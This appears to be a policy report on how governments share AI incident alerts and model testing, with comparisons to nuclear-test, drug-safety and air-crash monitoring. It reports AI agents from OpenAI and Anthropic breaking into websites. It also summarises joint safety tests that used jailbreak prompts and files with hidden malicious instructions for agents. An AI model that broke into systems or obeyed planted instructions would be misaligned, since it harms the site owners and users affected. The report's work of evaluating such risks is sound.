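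The Call could give the governments information they lack. Neither France nor Canada has a frontier developer, so on their own they could mostly report what victims had noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic have the logs, and if they send alerts to all the signatories, officials in Ottawa could learn of a dangerous fault without waiting for Washington to pass it on.

It is doubtful that the companies would do so in a difficult case. Without a deadline, a company can wait until its lawyers are comfortable. The US government, which did not sign, might also ask American companies to keep a warning to themselves, as it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from British testers. Adding a deadline for a first, very short alert would be useful and would take the companies little effort.

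### Early warning, false alarms and secrets

How certain a government should be before it sends an alert depends on how much time recipients would spend checking it and how much they would save if it were true. If each recipient spends one day checking an alert and avoids ten days of repairs when it is true, the alert is worth sending whenever the chance that it is true is above 10%. Most alerts sent under this rule could be false, and the rule would still save recipients time overall.

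Alerts are useful only while people keep reading them. After nine false alarms, a small ministry may not bother with the tenth. Senders can reduce this problem by stating how confident they are and promptly withdrawing mistaken alerts. Escalation needs stronger evidence because a mistake can do more harm. If three countries shut down a hospital system over a fault that does not exist, patients suffer. This is a good reason to keep alerts and escalation separate, so that officials can share a suspicion without asking anyone to act on it.

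An alert about a jailbreak can teach the recipient how to use it, and a rival may use it before the developer has a fix. The first message can usually leave out the method and give the product, the version, the danger and a temporary precaution. The details can follow once there is a fix, though recipients cannot check the claim themselves until then.

Rivals may find it easier to send messages that prevent a crisis than messages that help with safety in general. If an American AI agent is inside a Chinese network, Washington would reveal little by saying that the intrusion was unintended, naming the servers involved and promising to stop it, since Beijing can already see much of this. A report that someone has stolen an American model's weights would reveal far more, including a failure of security, and Washington would be especially unlikely to send it if it suspected a Chinese thief. In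 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their output, and China called the accusation groundless. A duty to report every theft of weights would probably fail between these two countries, even if it makes sense among allies.

The recipient also has reason to be suspicious, because a state could excuse a deliberate attack by claiming that its agent had escaped. The recipient cannot settle this during the first call. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, outside researchers needed six days on site to work out what its agents had done. The recipient can check sooner whether the intrusion stops when the sender says it will, and whether the sender preserves the logs and later hands over some of them. If the two sides agree on such steps in advance, the recipient can at least learn something from a refusal.

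Competition makes this harder. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, and Bessent warned in November that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But neither side gains from mistaking an accident for an attack, so a narrow channel for preventing that mistake has a better chance than a general exchange of safety information.

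Most countries would receive no information directly from a hotline between Washington and Beijing, even about incidents that happen to them. The websites that OpenAI's agents broke into, for example, included an Australian government data portal. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called for a hotline between the West and China, which governments could use to give early notice of an incident and verify facts while its cause was still unclear. That hotline would cover more countries, but would still leave out others, such as Kenya and Peru.

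Small states would also have to decide how much weakness to admit. If Kenya sent an alert saying "our hospitals' scheduling agent is failing and we cannot tell why", it would be asking for help, which the framework's "alert" outcome allows, but it would also be showing criminals where to look. Kenya could send the full message to a few partners that have specialists to lend, and give everyone else only the product, version and symptoms. Its national cyber response team could do this through the contacts it already uses for cyberattacks.

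## Sharing the work of testing models

The main group of governments that test AI models together includes Kenya, which may have few specialists to send to a failing hospital system. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

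The Network appears to have no common budget or permanent staff, and each institute supplied its own people for the joint tests. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes how members have narrowed the Network's purpose to the science of evaluation. The American member also has national aims. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), promised in February to continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

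The Network's members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance on best practice. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Guidance on testing agents is due to follow. Joint testing may have stalled, though. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded what each member did in the Network's three published exercises and found no exercise later than July 2025.

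### The three joint tests

| Published | Models | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, and a benchmark in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Singapore and UK; Australia and Japan repeated parts |
| July 2025 | Two agents in each half, all unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking | Singapore and UK; Australia, the EU, France and South Korea ran further tests |

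The first exercise was a rehearsal to find out whether three institutes would get the same score. The testers knew that the mathematics and reading tests were too easy to reveal much about the model. The US alone ran the multilingual test, on which the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

For the second exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them on both models and had a third model grade the answers. Native speakers at the institutes then checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but on privacy, English scored about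 8 and 14 percentage points below the best other language on the two models. The UK ran the hacking tests on Mistral Large, using one public benchmark and one that France had built for its own use.

The third exercise gave AI agents simulated tools, such as email and web search. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks asked for help with a crime. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions, or were easy to do carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets that included a password. An agent passed if it refused to help with the crime, ignored the hidden instructions or did the innocent task safely.

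One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. An agent could fail a task by doing harm, but also by refusing an innocent task or being unable to carry it out. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

In the half of the joint exercise that tested hacking, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score.

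### How small differences changed the scores

In the first exercise, Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9% on the mathematics test, while the British and American teams scored it at 94.8% and 96.4%. The three teams compared code and logs and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the software that extracted the final answer from the text, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which means more than 60% of the mistakes it had first counted against the model were faults in the test.

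On the reading test the teams chose different methods on purpose.

| Institute | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| US | Detailed instructions; model told to reason step by step | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions with four worked examples | 77.5 |
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |

The stated margins of error for the American and British scores were 0.3 and 0.4 points, each less than a twentieth of the gap between the two scores. These margins show how much a score would vary if the same team repeated the same test, but not how much it would vary if a different team ran it.

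None of these scores is wrong. The American score is closer to what a determined user could get out of the model, which is what a government needs if it wants to know whether the model could help an attacker. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and a school buying a reading assistant may prefer it.

Faults in the test environment can also make a model look less capable than it is. The instructions for one hacking puzzle in the third exercise gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and four out of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In a hacking test, underestimating a model is the more dangerous error, because a government may conclude that the model is harmless.

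Even the written results need careful reading. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's hacking score and barely affected the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the sensitive model as Model E in their detailed analysis but as Model F in their list of key findings. The Canadian and French sections also give different English scores for the same agent, 57.1% and 60%, although the main results came from a single run. With only 156 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so many of the gaps between languages could be due to chance.

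### Ways to share the work

The cheapest arrangements for a country are generally those in which it has to take the most on trust.

The British institute's Inspect and the Singaporean institute's Moonshot are open-source programs that run tests on a model, record what it does and score it. A country that installs one of them avoids much of the programming and can run a partner's test almost unchanged. In the third exercise, the testers used an American version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, even though the US did not take part.

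Two countries using the same free software can still run it with different settings. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that after the first exercise, members agreed on prompts for the hacking tests in advance, which saved time when they reviewed the results. Each country also has to find its own computing power and staff to run the software.

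**Specialisation.** Members can divide the work by language or by risk. The UK has led on hacking, Singapore has led on languages and fraud, and Canada handled Farsi and Cantonese. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's staff translated these into Hindi and replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money. Kenya's tasks could then also be used to test models in the main language of India, which is not a member.

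The drawback is that if only one institute understands a risk, nobody else can spot its mistakes. Everyone who relies on that institute also suffers when it loses access to new models, as the British institute did for a few weeks this autumn.

In a joint run, several institutes can run or grade the same test, which is how the members found the faults in the first exercise. Joint runs are slow. Three teams met every week between October and November 2024 to run three public benchmarks on one model. In the third exercise, France tried a different model and a different prompt for the AI judge, while South Korea varied the model's temperature and size. Joint runs are a good way to check a new method, but they would be too much work for every new model.

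A country can simply read a partner institute's report and act on it. To do this sensibly, it needs to know the exact version of the model, the prompts, the limits on length and attempts, and the grading rules. It should also ask how much the score changed when the testers varied these. The principles the Network published in February would help, since under them evaluators should explain their choices, state their uncertainty and make their tests repeatable in principle.

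Some details of model tests are too dangerous to publish. UK AISI notes that Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive material on weapons, hacking and jailbreaks. Partners can therefore hardly check tests in these areas, though they can check harmless ones more easily. A testing institute could let a vetted specialist from each partner country read the restricted material on its premises, which would be cheaper than repeating the test.

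### The EU's shared experts

Unlike members of the Network, EU countries have a legal right to ask for help with enforcement. Article 68 of the AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, and Article 69 lets member states call on them. Article 84 is also meant to supply laboratories.

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). Every EU country has at least one expert on the panel and none has more than three. At least 80% come from the EU and the associated countries of the European Free Trade Association, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The experts warn the AI Office about systemic risks from general-purpose models, advise on how to evaluate these models, and support the national authorities that check products on the market.

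The Commission has used the panel, convening it in October over the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. No member state appears to have announced borrowing an expert for a case of its own.

Borrowing an expert may also cost money. Under the original text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 69 Access to the Pool of Experts by the Member States*, countries "may be required to pay fees". A separate regulation is to set the amounts, taking account of cost-effectiveness and effective access. Fees would discourage frivolous requests but fall hardest on countries that cannot afford their own specialists. A discount for small authorities, or a few free days a year, would be an easy improvement.

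Article 84 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". These bodies would test AI products for national authorities, as EU testing facilities already can for other goods, and would give independent advice to the authorities, the Commission and the board of member-state representatives. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have announced any designation. An authority in a small EU country can ask for an adviser but, as far as is known, cannot send a product to a shared laboratory for testing.

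The EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They clarify which AI systems the AI Office alone supervises, and the Office's exclusive powers have applied since 2 August (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*). National authorities will need to borrow experts for fewer cases because the Office will handle some of the hardest, though they still have many other products to check.

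Countries outside the EU have no right to call on the panel or the planned laboratories. They could benefit from published methods and findings, but Kenya, for example, could not ask for a test of its hospital software.

### Testing on a small budget

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security has written advice for evaluators who lack time, money, computing power or access. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should first establish which decision the test will inform, who will make that decision, and what result would change it. They should then run a light test, and go further only if it shows signs of a problem. Their report should make its limitations clear.

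A health ministry choosing a chatbot could follow this advice by asking it 50 common patient questions in the local language and having two nurses grade the answers. If ten of the answers are dangerous, the ministry knows enough not to buy it. If the chatbot does well, the ministry could pay for a larger test of rarer and more serious problems.

The third joint exercise also showed how to save computing power. For the hacking puzzles, uncertainty about the score stopped falling after about five attempts, so the other five added little. The models also solved few additional puzzles after using about a million tokens, although the limit was 2.5 million per attempt. Halving the attempts to five and lowering the limit to one million would reduce the maximum for one model on all 40 Cybench puzzles from a billion tokens to 200 million. Stronger models may benefit more from extra tokens, so Seah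 and colleagues advise first trying different settings on a few representative tasks.

Other groups have kept costs down. The African research community Masakhane used computing credits from Google and OpenAI to build AfroBench, which tests models in 64 African languages. It then made a shorter version that is cheaper for others to run. South African universities tested how well models recognise sentiment in tweets, using their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. But all twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied had temporary resources, so a team that can test this year's model may be unable to test the next one.

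### Failures that English tests miss

A small institute can add most by testing in languages and settings that larger ones do not know. In the second joint exercise, models mixed languages in every language tested except English and French. In one privacy test, testers asked a model in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent. The model replied with nonsense about a village in the United States and a career in film, then switched to English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon lives. The answer revealed no secrets, but it would have been useless to a Telugu speaker who needed help.

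A good safety score in a local language can also mislead a regulator who sees only the score. In the third exercise, one agent scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. Canada's reviewers suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. The agents' tools failed more often in Farsi, and when the agents started a harmful task, they often finished it in English but got only partway in Farsi. The reviewers therefore expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

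Translating a test literally can leave in details that do not fit the local setting. One prompt about copyright used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping to copy it would not be illegal there.

### Results a country cannot check

Weaker members may do much of the work of a joint test and still receive results they cannot check. Adan and colleagues give good evidence of this. In all three exercises, the lead institutes also ran the main tests and built the tools to analyse them. Kenya annotated answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise and wrote new tasks for the third, but there is no record of it running a model in either. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules.

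Automatic scoring was also least reliable where outside checks mattered most. In the third exercise, AI judges disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers could correct the Kiswahili grades by hand, which a country that received only the automatic scores could not do.

Poverty is only part of the explanation, because Canada has no recorded model runs either. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Canada, and perhaps Kenya, may have chosen its role, and that the reports may leave out some of what the participants did. They also define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, so institutes without their own computing power predictably score badly on it.

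The worry is somewhat overstated, at least for the second exercise. Both models can be downloaded, and Singapore put the prompts and metrics in a public repository, so Kenya could have repeated the test without anyone's permission, provided it had the computing power.

Kenya could check the British institute's results by repeating only some of its tests. Suppose the institute reports that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests. Kenya could pick 100 of those requests at random, translate them into Kiswahili and have a native speaker grade the answers. If the model refused fewer than 84, Kenya would ask the institute for an explanation. A result that low would occur only about 2% of the time if the true refusal rate in Kiswahili were also 90%, but about 98% of the time if it were 75%. One person could probably grade 100 short answers in a day or two.

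Adan and colleagues go further, proposing that each participant lead at least one part of a joint test, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models for several years on written terms. Each participant could publish its own findings and keep using the prompts and tools it had helped to build. The testers would also check their AI judges in each language. Most of these conditions would be inexpensive for the stronger members. Direct access would be expensive, but a modest computing allowance for spot checks would help a lot.

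A country cannot spot-check a model it cannot use. The models named in the first two exercises were all available to download, and there is no record of any exercise using an unreleased model. Before a launch, a country that is not among the few testing the model has to rely on the testing institute's findings, unless the developer lets one of the country's specialists join the testing team.

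## How other fields pool technical monitoring

In other fields, governments routinely rely on measurements made by others. Few could, on their own, detect a nuclear test on another continent, spot a drug side effect that affects one patient in 50,000, or work out why an airliner crashed. Many share this work through a sensor network headquartered in Vienna, a database of drug side effects in Uppsala, Sweden, and regional crash investigation teams, such as one in West Africa.

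### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would outlaw all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 and has 187 signatories, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. Mayhew and Höfter (2024), in *Navigating the CTBTO*, counted nine that had not. A preparatory commission has nonetheless started monitoring on a provisional basis. Most people call it the CTBTO, after the organisation it is meant to become.

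States contribute sites and data. The full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and the commission had certified 293 of the stations by the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some stations measure ground shaking, some detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A host country does not decide which events to report. Most stations transmit automatically, and the data carry digital signatures so that the commission in Vienna can detect tampering.

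About 100 of the commission's 325 staff work at the International Data Centre, which does the analysis. Software detects signals at each station and works out which came from the same event, and then analysts correct the results. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* gives the schedule for this work.

| When | What states receive |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the event | Automatic list from the main seismic and ocean stations |
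| 4 hours | Second automatic list, which adds auxiliary seismic stations and low sound in the air |
| 6 hours | Third automatic list, with data that arrived late |
| Within 2 days | Bulletin that analysts have checked |
| About 3 days after a station samples the air | Checked report on radioactive material |

Shaking and sound can reveal an explosion but cannot prove that it was nuclear. That proof comes from radioactive material, which has to drift to a station before anyone can measure it, so reports on it may come weeks after those on shaking and sound. Analysts then run weather models backwards to find out where the material may have come from.

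Each state gets both the raw data and the analysis free of charge. The data centre reports the time, place, depth and size of an event, and leaves each government to judge whether somebody has broken the treaty. A government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna can repeat their work if it has a few seismologists.

Many governments do not, so the commission gives them software called "NDC in a box" (NDC stands for national data centre), training and sometimes computers. Since 2022 it has helped 17 states set up or revive a national data centre, including Somalia and Latvia in 2025. States can also use the network's data for tsunami warnings, which probably matter more to most coastal states than a distant nuclear test. Last year Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd states to sign agreements for this use.

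### Who pays for the test-ban network

The commission's 2026 budget is $139.3 million, counting one euro as one dollar, as the commission does in its accounts. That is more than one and a half times the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. Under CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), the signatories split the cost by the United Nations scale of assessment, adjusted to account for UN members that have not signed the treaty.

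The UN scale is based on the size of each country's economy and also takes account of income per head and debt, as GZERO Media explains. No country pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%. Before the adjustments, those limits give the following sums.

| Share | Who pays it | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | The largest payer, the United States | $30.6 million |
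| 0.01% | A least developed country at its upper limit | $13,900 |
| 0.001% | The smallest economies | $1,400 |

A poor country pays $13,900, about a fourteenth of a top specialist's salary at the British institute, and gets a vote and the same data as the United States. The commission tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails it can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. In 2025 the members chose the Auditor-General of Kenya, which pays a very small share of the budget, to audit the commission's accounts for the next two years.

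The weakness of this scale is that it depends on the largest payer. A state that has not paid in full within 365 days of the request loses its vote until it does, unless the commission accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States had lost its vote after running up $38 million in arrears since 2002. A rich state that does not mind losing its vote can still withhold the money.

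Something similar may be happening again. The commission had collected about 84% of its 2025 dues by the end of that year, down from roughly 94% for 2024. I calculate from the collection rates for the two currencies that about $22 million was unpaid. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists 104 states as having paid in full and 20, including the United States, as having paid in part. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, puts the US share at $29 million a year and says the country pays it in full, which the list contradicts. Unpaid US dues could account for most of the $22 million.

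CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 95 states that had paid that year's dues in full by 23 August 2026 and 27 that had paid in part. Kenya had paid in full, and China and Russia had paid in part. The United States was on neither list.

### Where the test-ban network fails

Some of the equipment is wearing out. In 2025 the commission worked on 62 projects to replace or rebuild parts of certified facilities. Mayhew and Höfter report that some signatories object to fully maintaining the network before the treaty takes effect, while others answer that neglect will cost more later and that the data are already useful. Members did give up $9.9 million of an earlier budget surplus to keep stations running.

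Countries that host auxiliary seismic stations must pay to run them, in addition to paying their modest dues. The commission admits that the running costs are a significant challenge for developing countries, so a country can afford its dues but not its part of the network. The EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped. Two Indonesian stations resumed operation in 2025, and others in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka needed work to stabilise them.

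A more basic limit is that the network cannot always identify the cause of very small events. In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and China denied it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* quotes an American official who gave the exact minute and a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd (2026), the commission's executive secretary, said the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at that time, but they were too small for the data alone to reveal the cause.

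The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and it detected all six tests that North Korea has declared (Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Checking for anything smaller would require an on-site inspection, which the treaty provides for only once it is in force. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, concluded that the commission could not investigate the American claim any further.

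Still, because the data were shared, other governments could examine the two signals themselves and see how little they proved, rather than having to choose between the American and Chinese accounts.

### Medicines

The WHO's drug-monitoring programme began in 1968 in response to the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects before doctors in different countries connected the cases. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has run the programme since 1978.

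Each member country names a national centre to collect reports of suspected side effects and send them to VigiBase, a global database. Each report describes what happened to one patient, and whoever files it need not prove that the drug was responsible. By February 2025 VigiBase held more than 40 million reports from over 180 members, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The global medicines safety database*.

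The database had 31.3 million reports in June 2022 (Uppsala Monitoring Centre), so it has been growing by about 3.5 million a year. The centre's staff of around 200 would each have to read more than 17,000 new reports a year to cover them all, so they use statistics to choose which ones to read.

The basic method compares how often a drug and a reaction appear together with how often they would do so by chance. The expected number is:

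reports on the drug × reports of the reaction ÷ all reports

Suppose a drug appears in 10,000 of 40 million reports, and liver failure appears in 40,000. By chance, about 10 reports should mention both. If 40 do, the combination deserves a closer look.

Small numbers need more caution, since one report where the database predicts 0.1 is already ten times the expected figure. The centre's measure, called the information component, deals with this by adding a half to both numbers before comparing them:

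IC = log<sub>2</sub>((observed + ½) ÷ (expected + ½))

The 40 liver cases score 1.95, or nearly four times the expected number. The single report scores 1.32, or two and a half times the expected number instead of ten times. Specialists then read the individual reports, because a high score does not prove that the drug caused the harm. Doctors may be prescribing it to people whose livers were already failing.

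This method works without knowing how many people take the drug, because the rest of the database supplies the baseline. Analysts could likewise use an AI database without companies' user numbers, by checking whether a chatbot's share of self-harm reports is unusually large compared with its share of all reports. A sudden rush of reports about one kind of harm could still distort the result.

Pooled reports have revealed risks that a single country would have struggled to see. In 2005 Sanz and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Uppsala centre, published a study in *The Lancet* of withdrawal symptoms in newborns whose mothers had taken SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. By November 2003 the database held 93 suspected cases, 64 of them involving paroxetine. A country with a twentieth of those cases would have had four or five, spread over several years. The researchers judged the 93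 cases enough to suspect a causal link and advised doctors to be careful with SSRIs in pregnancy, especially paroxetine.

Members can search the pooled database and use the centre's tools and expertise, in return for sending data regularly (Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*). The centre can warn them of a possible risk, but only a national regulator can change a drug's label or take it off the market. Responsibilities are divided the same way in Vienna, but medical reports are more sensitive because they contain private details, so the public sees only totals.

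The centre is a self-funded non-profit foundation that works under an agreement between Sweden and the WHO (Uppsala Monitoring Centre). It earns most of its income by licensing a dictionary of medicines, which drug companies need for their own safety records, so it doesn't depend on 180 governments paying on time. Some of its customers are companies it helps to monitor, which could tempt it to be lenient with them. But the dictionary is a standard that the whole industry uses, so no single company could easily threaten to stop buying it.

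### The missing reports

Most drug side effects never reach the database. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Busy doctors forget to report reactions or don't suspect the drug. Under-reporting happens in rich countries as well as poor ones.

Poorer countries, however, contribute far fewer reports. In 2016 Ampadu and colleagues found that Africa had supplied less than 1% of the reports in VigiBase, although about a sixth of the world's people lived there. Gambia, Burundi, the Central African Republic and Guinea-Bissau became full members only in 2021–22, more than fifty years after the programme began. Even after joining, a country may not have enough doctors with time to file reports.

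Comparing expected and observed numbers of reports partly makes up for missing reports, because it works on a small sample as long as people report different reactions in roughly the right proportions. It cannot help with a medicine that people take mainly in countries that send almost no reports. Africa's share of cases in the two main AI incident databases is already a little higher than its share of drug reports was in 2015, but it could easily fall if official reports replace cases from the press.

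### Plane crashes

Under international rules on air accidents, the country where a plane crashes must investigate, but it may hand all or part of the work to another country or a regional body. The countries where the plane was registered, operated, designed and built can send representatives. The investigation is meant to prevent future accidents, and courts deal with blame separately.

Many small countries have too few aircraft accidents to keep an investigation team in practice. In June 2009, the members of the Banjul Accord Group agreed to set up a joint agency, the Banjul Accord Group Accident Investigation Agency (BAGAIA) (ICAO's *BAGs signing ceremony*). BAGAIA's *RAIO Experience and Feedback* (2024) lists the group's seven members as Cabo Verde, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone.

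Sharing makes sense when serious accidents are rare. If each of the seven had one every ten years on average, a national team would have a 61% chance of seeing none in five years. A team that served all seven would have only a 3% chance of seeing none, and would work on a new accident about every 17 months.

When a member needs help investigating a crash, it provides the wreckage, flight recorders, witnesses and legal authority, and the regional agency, BAGAIA, or a more experienced neighbour provides investigators. Nigeria has the strongest national bureau and has supported both Liberia and Ghana, according to Ghana News Agency's *Aviation Safety* (2025). The member receives, free of charge, findings it can use to prevent another crash. BAGAIA's commissioner, Charles Erhueh, said in 2022 that the agency's founding rules forbid it to charge for investigations (BusinessDay).

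BAGAIA also helps members build their own teams. When Erhueh took over in October 2019, only Nigeria and Cabo Verde had working investigation authorities. Omoh reports in *Accident Investigation, regional aviation safety cooperation* that five of the seven states had set one up by the time Erhueh left in October 2025. This is a good record for a small agency, but the figures come from Erhueh's own account of his term, and a new authority may have very few trained investigators.

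Yearly dues fund the agency, and members often pay them late. During the Covid pandemic, unpaid dues delayed training and equipment purchases (Business & Financial Times, *Fulfil financial obligations to ensure safe airspace*). In July 2025 Erhueh was still asking for that year's dues, and seemed willing to collect older debts later: "Let us focus on paying the current year" (Radio Nigeria, *Funding Crisis Looms as BAGAIA Struggles With Mounting Arrears*). He also complained of limited participation by member states (Omoh, *BAGAIA Seeks Greater Support, Funding from BAG States*).

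The agency's leadership has also been fragile. When Erhueh left, the agency had not announced a successor, so he handed over to a board of directors that was only a few months old.

The members have agreed on a better source of income than dues, a charge of one dollar on every passenger who leaves on an international commercial flight. BusinessDay reports that the charge was to start in stages on 1 January 2026 and apply fully by 2030, when it would replace the dues. It would fund BAGAIA, the group itself and a sister organisation that oversees aviation safety. Airlines would presumably collect the money with the ticket, so it would not depend on finance ministries sending payments. But the charge would have raised almost nothing during the pandemic, when hardly anyone was flying.

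### Measuring AI without the company's consent

An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the government responsible cooperates, but AI produces no equivalent signal. Chatham House notes that most AI systems run on private infrastructure that authorities cannot observe. As a stopgap, it suggests that outsiders use public interfaces to monitor how the systems behave, much as financial regulators watch a market before they inspect a firm.

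A shared centre could do a basic version of this quite cheaply. If it sent 300 test prompts, each in 30 languages, to 20 popular chatbots every day, it would collect 180,000 answers a day. Assuming each answer cost one cent to obtain and grade by machine, that would cost about $660,000 a year. The centre could give every member the answers as well as the scores, as the CTBTO does with its signals. In January, such a centre could have told Indonesia and the UK on the same morning whether Grok's new filters were working.

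A service that tests chatbots from outside would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were running inside OpenAI. A company could also block the service's test accounts, whereas nobody can block seismic waves. Members of the test-ban network know that it misses explosions below roughly 500 tonnes. Nobody could give a similar figure for the chatbot-testing service, so a month without alarms would be much harder to interpret.

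Raw AI monitoring data is also harder to share than seismic records, which contain no private conversations or trade secrets. Answers to a centre's own prompts would be almost as safe to share, except those on weapons or hacking, but users' conversations and a developer's internal logs would not be. For those, the Uppsala arrangement, which gives authorised officials full records and everyone else totals, is a better model than the one in Vienna.

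### Products that keep changing

A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so a report from 1995 and one from 2025 can count toward the same pattern. AI products change much faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July break-in, and by late September the company had launched GPT-6 Sol. If a fault produces ten reports a month and analysts need 30 to be confident, they will take three months to be ready to warn people about a model, and by then its successor will be arriving.

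A product may also change while its name stays the same. In one week in January, X twice changed what the Grok account would do with photographs, and users would still have reported "Grok" each time.

This weakens the comparison but does not invalidate it. Drug safety records can identify an ingredient, a brand and a batch, and an AI record could identify the model family, the version and the date of use. Analysts could then look for a fault in one version, or across the family if the developer had carried it over. The dictionary would need constant upkeep, and developers would have to announce every significant change, including those to filters and hidden instructions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system along these lines for reporting AI's harmful effects, but they also describe the industry as systematically opaque in key areas.

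AI is easier to study than medicine in one respect. Researchers cannot give the same patient the same drug a thousand times to see how often a reaction occurs, but Anthropic did something close to that with Mythos 5 by replaying its decisions under different conditions. If developers keep old versions of their models and let investigators use them, a handful of good reports could be enough to start an experiment, without waiting for 93 cases.

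### Crashes, wreckage and servers

When an airliner goes missing, relatives, airports and insurers all notice, and the wreckage usually lies in a country that has the right to examine it. But an AI agent's break-in can go unnoticed for days, so an AI investigation team on the Banjul model would depend on some other system to detect incidents.

An AI investigation would also need evidence from abroad, and aviation offers an encouraging example of how to get it. Liberia does not have the design records of an American jet, but international rules oblige other governments to provide the relevant information they have when its investigators ask. The rules also provide for experts from the country that built the plane to take part. Airlines carry flight recorders because regulators require them to. Rules for AI could require developers to keep comparable records of what their agents do, and oblige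 a developer's home government to help foreign investigators obtain them.

Such rules would be worth little unless the United States agreed to them. It would probably also be the largest contributor if states financed a shared AI body by the UN scale. The CTBTO has already had trouble with a member that can withhold a fifth of its budget, and an AI body would depend on the United States for both money and evidence.

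## Proposals for a shared AI monitoring body

A shared AI monitoring body could operate more easily without American funding than without American companies' records. Recent proposals fall into four designs, which differ in how much funding and access to records they need.

| Design | Members | Data | Powers | Rough yearly cost | What it needs from the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional institute | States in one region | Local-language tests; members' incident reports | Advice | $2 million | Early access to models; perhaps computing power |
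| Club of states without frontier developers | About 30 states | Tests of released models; records that members' laws can demand | Shared conditions of sale | $88 million | Early access to models; developers' logs |
| Trusted intermediary | Companies and governments | Confidential company reports | None | $4 million | Companies' willingness, and their governments' permission |
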